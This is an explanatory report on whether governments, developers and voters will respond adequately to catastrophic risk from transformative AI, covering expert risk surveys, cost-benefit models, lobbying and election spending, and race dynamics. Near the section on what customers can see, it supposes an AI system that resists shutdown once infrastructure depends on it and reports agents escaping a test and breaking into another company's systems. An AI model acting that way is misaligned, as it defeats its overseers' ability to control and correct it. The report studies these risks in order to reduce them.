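# Will governments, companies, universities and the press respond adequately to the risk from transformative AI?

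## What is being asked, and what would count as an adequate response?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving), whose staff used it this way in 2016. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that the term describes AI by its effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a system can do. The definition is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found it far from obvious what a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would look like, and Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that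 most people who met the phrase misunderstood it.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, by accident or through misuse. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), describes two routes. Someone with access to a datacentre full of expert-level AI biochemists could design a virus worse than smallpox, or a superintelligent system could itself become the danger, much as an alien spacecraft heading for Earth would be. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very expensive or impossible.

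Elites, in this debate, are the people whose decisions direct governments, large firms, universities and the press. They include the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Observers disagree about whether these people will notice the danger and deal with it in time, or will do too little, act too late or do the wrong thing. The answer affects how a good deal of money and effort should be spent, because people outside government and industry can add little by working on the problem if leaders will handle it anyway.

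### Muehlhauser's question and the argument for hope

Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, when he wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). In it he asked whether the world's decision-makers could be trusted to handle human-level AI, and whatever followed it, without the special efforts that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the danger, thought necessary.

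He listed four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed that AI was around the corner had not taken safety very seriously, even though their belief gave them the most reason to. Elites had handled other important matters badly, including climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. And AI might arrive rather suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

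He contrasted these with an argument for hope and credited its structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks. The argument has three steps.

1. **Visible signals will come before human-level AI.** Conceptual insights often take years of tweaking before they work. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly climbed along smooth curves. Tests on which a machine matches people influence perceptions, and they should come faster as AI gets closer. Observers could also chart progress towards recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Muehlhauser thought this ability probably "AI-complete", that is, as hard as building human-level AI in the first place, so it would be unlikely to turn up in an otherwise unimpressive machine.
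2. **Given such signals, elites will take safety measures.** Governments took effective measures against asteroids and devote large resources to climate change. Leaders' own selfish interests favour reducing AI risk in a way that they may not favour cutting emissions. Information is also easier to get as time goes on.
3. **Those measures will suffice.** Leaders can find the best expert opinion by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose readiness to act engineers can readily adjust. Early AI systems could help to solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races might not be insurmountable.

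Muehlhauser offered the argument for discussion without endorsing it in this form. He admitted that it was not deductively valid as it stood, and added that Shulman did not necessarily accept the details. He had doubts about each step. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%, thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. Shortly afterwards, in *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the whole question "probably not", but said it was worth more investigation. MIRI then commissioned a study of how policy-makers had handled comparable events, which it summarised in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013).

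Readers of the original post disagreed most sharply about the support for the second step. One commenter objected that selfishness does not favour caution at all, because a developer who holds back loses money, pride and perhaps the credit for being first, while the harm from carelessness falls on the whole world. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Another commenter answered that AI, unlike climate change, can prompt the thought "I or my family will die of this", which ought to bring private and public interest closer together. This is a fair answer, but it applies only to leaders who believe the thought.

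A commenter's comparison with three other problems is still useful for the third step. Governments knew a cheap remedy for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They also know the remedy for carbon dioxide, but find it expensive. Nearly everyone wants a remedy for computer hacking, but nobody has found one. If AI safety resembles hacking, willing and well-informed leaders could still fail.

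The events of 2025 and 2026 bear more directly on the step about signals than on the other two. Frontier models now produce the kind of test result Muehlhauser had in mind. Jones notes that as early as December 2024, OpenAI previewed a model that scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, where doctoral students in the relevant field score about 70%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have spoken publicly of the danger as well as the promise. A reader suggested in 2013 that "visible signals" ought to mean signals of danger, since machines had long outdone people at some tasks. That narrower condition is also easier to meet now. ASIS International describes underground markets that sell AI-generated ransomware. It also describes an international report that treats loss of control as a risk for governments to consider.

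In this debate, a "warning shot" is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda.

So the dispute is now about whether leaders act on what they see, and whether they do enough. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same international report, many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. The UK government also runs an AI Security Institute (AISI) that tests frontier models. Whether this counts as success depends heavily on what "just fine" meant.

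### Three ways to fill in "adequate"

The phrase was ambiguous, as one of the optimists noticed. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell whose views *Elites and AI* records, expected elites to handle AI risk as well as humans can. But in the comments on the first post, he pointed out that this did not make the risk low. People might correctly conclude that building an AI would almost certainly kill everyone and adopt policies to prevent it, but those policies could still fail at some point in the next ten thousand years.

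In this report, a response is adequate if it is early and strong enough to reduce the risk to a stated tolerable level; a good try that falls short of that is not adequate. This definition leaves open what level is tolerable, how much it is worth giving up to reach it, and how early is early enough. People judge responses by each of these separately, and anyone who calls a response adequate or inadequate needs to say which standard they are using.

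### A tolerable level of risk

Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power treat some levels of risk as too high to accept, and they require manufacturers and operators to reduce the risk. Applying this standard to AI requires an estimate of the risk that would remain after people had taken reasonable measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides one using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers over further rounds.

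The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Participants judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur in the five years to 2030.

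They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or spread by themselves) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they put both at 12%. The estimate for competitive dynamics (harm from a race between developers or states) fell further, from 16.6% to 7%, and the one for misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9%. Estimates for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment,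 and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and would probably trigger compulsory measures. By that standard, even a sensible, affordable effort is inadequate. Their panel assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most exposed.

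These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The survey defined an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That is far broader than mass death or a permanent loss of human control, so an estimate from a panellist who pictured an expensive cyberattack is little guide to the risk of extinction. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, in which around 800 million people die.

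The researchers described the scenario's pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that a concrete figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that each expert may therefore have imagined a different package of policies. This means nobody can check whether a real government has done what the panel had in mind. The survey also did not cover which measures would work.

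The direction of the finding seems more reliable than the numbers. When the experts assumed more effort, expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but a substantial risk remained in every case. Even if the panel overstated everything tenfold, the remaining chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be 1.2% in five years, or about one in eighty. Whether that is tolerable is a question of values that the study does not settle. It uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks and gives no lower figure at which the danger would become acceptable.

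### What a cost-benefit calculation would spend

Economists instead ask how much a society should give up to reduce the risk, given how much people value their own lives. They consider a response adequate if the society spends about that much and spends it well.

Jones started from Covid-19. The United States gave up roughly 4% of a year's GDP, in lost economic activity, in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the chance of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He then built a model of a person who divides income between consumption now and protection against a single extinction risk, which strikes, if it strikes, at the end of a period of some years. This person should keep adding to protection until the last dollar buys exactly as much in expected future life as it costs in present enjoyment. Rearranged, that condition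 becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side compares spending on safety with spending on everything else. The risk is *δ* (delta), and *η* (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is roughly 180.

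For a first estimate, Jones cautiously assumed that the risk of extinction over two decades is 1%, and that 1% more spending would reduce that risk by 0.01% of its original level. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model gives a much larger answer, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, mainly because spending is far more effective in it. He assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The table shows how the answer changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

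| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk, ten years) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% before any spending | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Five years until the danger arrives | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

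Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations over a wide range of values, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1% of them, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The simulations therefore support large spending on most assumptions, but they cannot rule out the case in which money does no good. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said that the right figure was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

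Other economists and philosophers reach similar conclusions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even using the low risk estimates of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. Their figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, whereas Jones allows for tools that only partly work. Carl Shulman, who also supplied the structure of the argument for hope, and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Their argument doesn't rely on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

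*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who also weighs costs against benefits but finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present, because rules would delay a technology of extraordinary value. A person could accept both his position and Jones's, because Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer, while McGinnis worries about what regulation would prevent. That person could favour heavy spending on safety research but oppose pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

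Another objection is that such a calculation makes no sense when nobody can say how probable the disaster is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" in such cases, and that regulators should then look for the cheapest way to get it. On this view, regulators again aim for a tolerable level of risk, and use cost only to choose how to reach it.

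### Acting in time

Even a large response can come too late to work, as the cryptographer Wei Dai argued in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. People can control AI systems of roughly human ability or less by familiar means, such as reward and punishment, trade and law, but Dai thought these would fail against a system much more capable than people. He expected their success until then to lull elites into investing more in capability and less in the harder kinds of control, which depend on solving difficult philosophical problems, and that takes a long time. By the time leaders understood this, even an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might be too late, because there might not be enough people with the necessary talent to recruit. He imagined that a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find better methods would follow, but would probably make no difference.

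*Elites and AI* also records the view of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected a gentler course. He thought it would become clear some time ahead, perhaps years, that AI able to compete with people across the board was coming. Before facing any hard problem of control, people would have met slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, and commercial incentives would have pushed them to solve those. Both men imagine steady progress and plenty of practice, but they disagree about whether people can learn what they need for stronger systems by practicing on weaker ones. If they can, leaders can safely learn as they go. If the lessons from weaker systems are misleading, adequate action has to begin while everything still appears to be under control, which is when it is hardest to justify to voters or shareholders.

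In Jones's model, a shorter deadline raises both the best level of annual spending and the risk that remains. With twenty years to go, the best plan spends 10.2% of GDP a year and leaves a risk of 0.62%. With five years, it spends 16.9% a year and leaves a risk of 0.78%. The model probably understates the harm from delay, because it treats the years before the danger as a single period in which late spending protects as well as early spending, and that is not true of research with a long lead time.

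### When the standards disagree

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, whether a government's response is adequate can depend on whether it is judged by a cost-benefit test or by a limit on tolerable risk. A government that spent 15.8% of GDP for ten years, far more than anything now under discussion, would pass the cost-benefit test. A 0.67% chance of human extinction would remain, however, and no amount of spending could reduce it below 0.5%. If a regulator set the limit at 0.1%, the government would fail, and it could pass only by stopping development of the technology. If the limit were 1%, the government could pass without doing anything, even though it would be forgoing protection well worth the price.

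The tests also give different answers when remedies are poor. If money could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk and the other baseline assumptions held, the best level of spending in the model would be zero. An economist could then call inaction correct, even though the whole risk remained. Someone who started from a tolerable level of risk would instead conclude that being unable to reduce a danger is a reason not to create it.

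The timing of a response may not match its size or its effect on the risk. A crash programme in the final year before a dangerous system appeared could spend 15.8% of that year's GDP, the yearly share in Jones's baseline, and still be the scramble that Dai described. Companies adopted their voluntary safety frameworks before any catastrophe, which counts in their favour, but the frameworks may do little to lower the risk because a company can rewrite its promises when they become expensive.

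## Why might leaders who share the danger still do too little?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill presidents, chief executives, newspaper editors and their children. If leaders understand that, selfishness ought to make them careful. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, made this argument briefly in an exchange recorded in *Elites and AI*. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor had compared AI with nuclear technology, which arrived in wartime, and expected people to handle AI badly. Salamon disagreed, arguing that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody profits if runaway AI kills everyone. She concluded that people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together.

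Paul Christiano described how such an incentive might work from day to day. If a company's AI systems often misread instructions or do things nobody asked for, customers won't pay much for them. The company then gains about as much from better control as from better capability, and the worse its control is, the more it gains by improving it. Christiano compared this to a control system in robotics, which measures an error and corrects it. He expected the incentive to apply at each step as developers moved from easier control problems to harder ones.

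Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was less sure that self-preservation works on this scale. He wrote that individuals clearly have the instinct, but that people had often deceived themselves and one another about nuclear weapons, which made the danger much greater. Leaders may take the chance even without such dishonesty, because someone who believes in the danger and values her own life can still have good selfish reasons to do so.

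### A large gain and a sliver of the loss

Salamon's point is about what happens after a catastrophe, but leaders decide beforehand, when the catastrophe is only a possibility. If it doesn't happen, the developer who went ahead does profit.

Take an invented example. The head of an AI company must choose between releasing a powerful system now and testing it for another year. Releasing it now is worth $100 million to her, and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. She values her own survival and her family's at $1 billion, a hundred times the figure that American agencies use for one life. If she is purely selfish, she goes ahead whenever

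G > p × L

where *G* is her gain, *p* is the probability of catastrophe that her decision adds, and *L* is what she personally would lose. Here *p* × *L* is 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million. Her gain is a hundred times larger, so she releases the system.

If each life is valued at $1 million, a tenth of the American figure, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $8 trillion. She bears about one eight-millionth of that expected loss, and the rest is an externality borne by everyone else.

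In this example she would hold back only if the release added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, so self-preservation deters her only from the very largest gambles. Taking the danger seriously also makes less difference than one might expect, because she could think the total risk from AI was 20% and still believe that her own release added very little to it, and even less if a rival would release a similar system anyway.

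The economist James Miller applied similar reasoning to investors, in a passage that *Elites and AI* quotes. A man at the races thinks a horse's odds are too poor to bet on, until he reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. He then bets everything he has, because either he will win or the loss won't matter. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely. The story also leaves out the most common way to lose money on AI, which is for the product to fail without the world ending. But it shows a real weakness in the self-preservation argument. A small investor has little selfish reason to withhold his money, because it barely changes whether anyone builds a dangerous system, yet thousands of such investors together can fund the whole project.

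Salamon's argument also covers only disasters that nobody survives. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would leave many leaders alive. A small group that used an AI system to seize a government could reasonably expect to benefit.

Governments face a version of the executive's problem. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which means it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. A country with 4% of the world's people that pays for safety research gets roughly 4% of the benefit, and other countries get the rest for free. Sekeris (2015) attributed the failure to act on climate change to this kind of problem, the "tragedy of the commons", rather than to irrational leaders.

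Free-riding is a weaker explanation for a very large country. If the United States, with about 340 million people, cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at the official value of $10 million per life. An expensive safety programme could therefore be worthwhile even if the government counted only American lives, which fits Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. If an American government spends far less than that, free-riding by other countries doesn't fully explain it, and we also have to look at what the officials themselves stand to gain or lose.

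### What voters reward

An American president's term lasts four years. Preparing for a disaster costs money immediately, but the disaster may come under a later president or not at all. A flood that strikes once in fifty years on average has only about an 8% chance of striking in a given term. A president who pays for flood defences will therefore probably have no prevented damage to show voters at the next election.

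Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters give presidents any credit for preparing for disasters. They combined county records from almost all of the United States on votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide shifts in each election, so neither a county's lasting loyalty to one party nor a national recession could produce the result.

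When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimated that each extra dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and a discounted total of about $15 over its whole life.

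Federal budgets matched what voters rewarded. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 one, even counting new grants to fire departments after the September 11 attacks. Officials at the federal emergency agency told the researchers that one reason for the shift was criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, which had focused on the government's failures to help victims.

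The title of Healy and Malhotra's paper blames short-sighted voters, but their own tests give that explanation little support. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term than for other projects. They seem to have responded to who received the money. Payments to individuals won votes, whereas relief spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris, won none. If that is the reason, the prospects for AI safety are poor, because preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone but pays no individual directly.

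These tests don't fully rule out short-sightedness. A flood wall finished within a term may not be needed for decades, so impatient voters would have ignored it too. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of press coverage, so they could not tell whether voters disregarded preparedness or had never heard of it. Counties that had favoured the president's party also received more relief. The researchers controlled for earlier votes, but this favouritism could still be inflating the estimated reward for relief.

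*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of later research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think, and that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by offering it. This and Healy and Malhotra's finding may both be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people can be interested in a policy without basing their vote on it. If the problem is that legislators misread the public, better information could change their behaviour without any change in the voters.

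Short terms of office may matter less for AI than for floods. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey were judging a five-year period, hardly longer than one presidential term. A president who believed them would expect to face the danger while in office, but would still struggle to get credit for preventing it.

### Dangers outside anyone's experience

People learn to manage many shared problems by suffering from them. Fishing villages that overfish their waters, for example, can agree on limits and try again. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued that this kind of learning fails for rare catastrophes, and he identified three reasons people neglect them.

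The first cause is what Wiener called the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they underrate unprecedented events. The second is what he called "mass numbing", which means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The third is underdeterrence. Courts normally discourage carelessness by threatening damages or prison, but that threat means little to a company if the damages would far exceed what it could pay, or if no courts would survive the disaster.

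*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contrasts extinction risks with the tragedy of the commons. Societies can overcome the latter by learning from experience, but leaders who wait for an extinction before acting will have no chance to apply what they learn. Wiener considers this inability to learn a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty alone. He still wants careful analysis first, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely, as might happen if rules on AI delayed vaccine research.

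Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about risks of this kind, whereas the public tends to worry more than experts about vivid and familiar ones. AI in late 2026 only partly fits that pattern, because the public is not indifferent to it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report on the November elections to Congress, cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres, but people can see and hear data centres and blame them for their electricity bills, and that anger may never turn into support for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Alarming incidents might supply some of the missing experience of such dangers, if leaders heed them.

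### Campaign money on both sides

A rule that delays a new model costs a few companies a lot of money each, while everyone else benefits only slightly. Each company therefore has far more reason to hire lobbyists than an ordinary citizen does. We would expect well-funded opposition to costly safety rules, and the United States in 2026 provides a test.

The leading developers increased their lobbying. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*,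 2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, calculated in the second quarter that six large technology companies had about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

These sums show how much access the companies wanted, but not what they asked for. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbying topics included cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Competitors might need that protection to cooperate on safety. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and a bill to protect children online, among other things.

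Election spending is easier to interpret because the two main networks took opposite sides. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants a single, light set of federal rules in place of stricter state laws, while Public First wants tighter regulation. The table combines NDTV Profit's figures with donor details from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

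| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50m together); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25m together) | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1m) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
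| Primary race of Alex Bores | $8m against him | $15m for him |

Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his primary in June even though the safety side outspent its opponents almost two to one in that race. The safety side also spent more overall. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in Infobae's report on lobbying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. That may be true of lobbying, but it is wrong about the elections.

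Amodei's donations in support of AI rules suggest that the industry is not united against them, since he runs a frontier developer. He may be donating because he fears the technology, or because rules would favor a company that already meets them better than its rivals do.

It is also hard to tell how much the anti-regulation money achieved. Leading the Future had 41 victories, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. The Bores race also cost it a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees objected. Just before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in that election. The observers he interviewed thought the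 groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Equal spending by the two networks still favours the side that wants to block a federal law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents need to succeed at only one of these stages to block it.

The cryptocurrency industry's political spending set an encouraging precedent for the AI industry. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major bill on stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) later became law, according to an article on the office website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat. This sequence doesn't prove that the money produced the law, but it helps explain why AI investors copied the method. They face a harder task because a politician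 who sides with them now risks offending many voters.

### What customers can see

Christiano's argument would make much of this less worrying. If companies lose money whenever their systems are hard to control, they will work on control without prompting from politicians. He is probably right about many failures. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files or a customer service system that insults people will lose business, so its developer has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

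Christiano's comparison with a control system also shows where his argument could fail, because such a system corrects only the error its sensor measures. A thermostat in the hall will keep the hall warm while the pipes freeze in the attic. Customers are the sensor in his scheme, so the market corrects only failures that they notice, that harm them, and that appear while there is still time to fix them.

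Two AI systems could do the same work equally well for years, even if one would always accept being switched off and the other would resist once enough factories and power stations depended on it. Customers who could not tell them apart would pay the same price for both. If finding the difference took a year of research, the company that did it would bear the cost and gain no extra sales. Christiano thought the incentive to improve control was strongest when control was worst, but in this case it would be close to zero.

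A defender of Christiano can answer that serious flaws seldom stay completely hidden. Weaker systems may show the same tendency in a clumsier form, and a buyer about to hand over a power station will ask for better evidence than a trouble-free trial. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This gives the reply some support, because a failure of control short of catastrophe came to light and gave OpenAI a reason to work on the problem. But the agents were taking part in a test, not serving customers, and the victim was another company. Any pressure on OpenAI came at least partly from outside the market, including a demand from the Federal Trade Commission for information about safety incidents.

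Wei Dai's fear that early success would lull people into neglecting the harder kinds of control applies here too. The commercial incentive could add to the problem, because a company earns as much from a system that only appears controllable as from one that is. How far Christiano's argument holds therefore depends on whether dangerous flaws show up early in ordinary use. If they don't, somebody has to look for them before customers have reason to complain, and needs the power to delay a profitable release if they find one.

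## Does competition make caution too costly?

A company that spends a year looking for hidden flaws gives its rivals a year to overtake it. Governments face the same problem, and the economist James Miller feared that it could make them fail even if they fully understood the danger. *Elites and AI* quotes a passage from his book *Singularity Rising* in which he imagined that the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI, and that each can develop it slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes it less likely that the AI destroys humanity.

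If China goes slowly, the United States may prefer to go quickly, because that gives it a much better chance of being first, and the winner could shut down every rival project. If China goes quickly, the United States may feel it has to do the same, because otherwise China will probably win. China reasons the same way. So both countries rush, although each would be better off if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to go slowly doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

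Miller's story of the man at the races involves no rival. In it, the danger merely fails to deter people from going ahead, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they also lose by holding back. Miller allowed only two speeds, however, so we can't work out from his argument how much safety a competitor would give up.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's own *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

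Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the runner-up has two options.

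- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*.

The runner-up cuts its safety if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

s > d / e

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without the runner-up overtaking it is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra, and explain that at this point the gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

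Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up would get almost 0.8 by overtaking and only 0.5 by letting the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety falls to 0.4. The runner-up then gets 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

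With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety, because the runner-up gets 0.8 by letting the leader win and slightly less by overtaking it.

Nobody in the 60% case is ignorant or reckless. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, they would get 1 and 0.5, so both would gain from an agreement to do so. But the runner-up could raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement, which is the problem Miller described.

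### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, and varied how much the teams know. The table applies their formulas with a maximum of 2, so the capability gap between two teams can be up to twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
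|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. When capabilities are public, this happens because the leader's average advantage over the second team shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The researchers were surprised to find that more information also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions. Without any information about capabilities, it could only guess whether cutting them would change the result.

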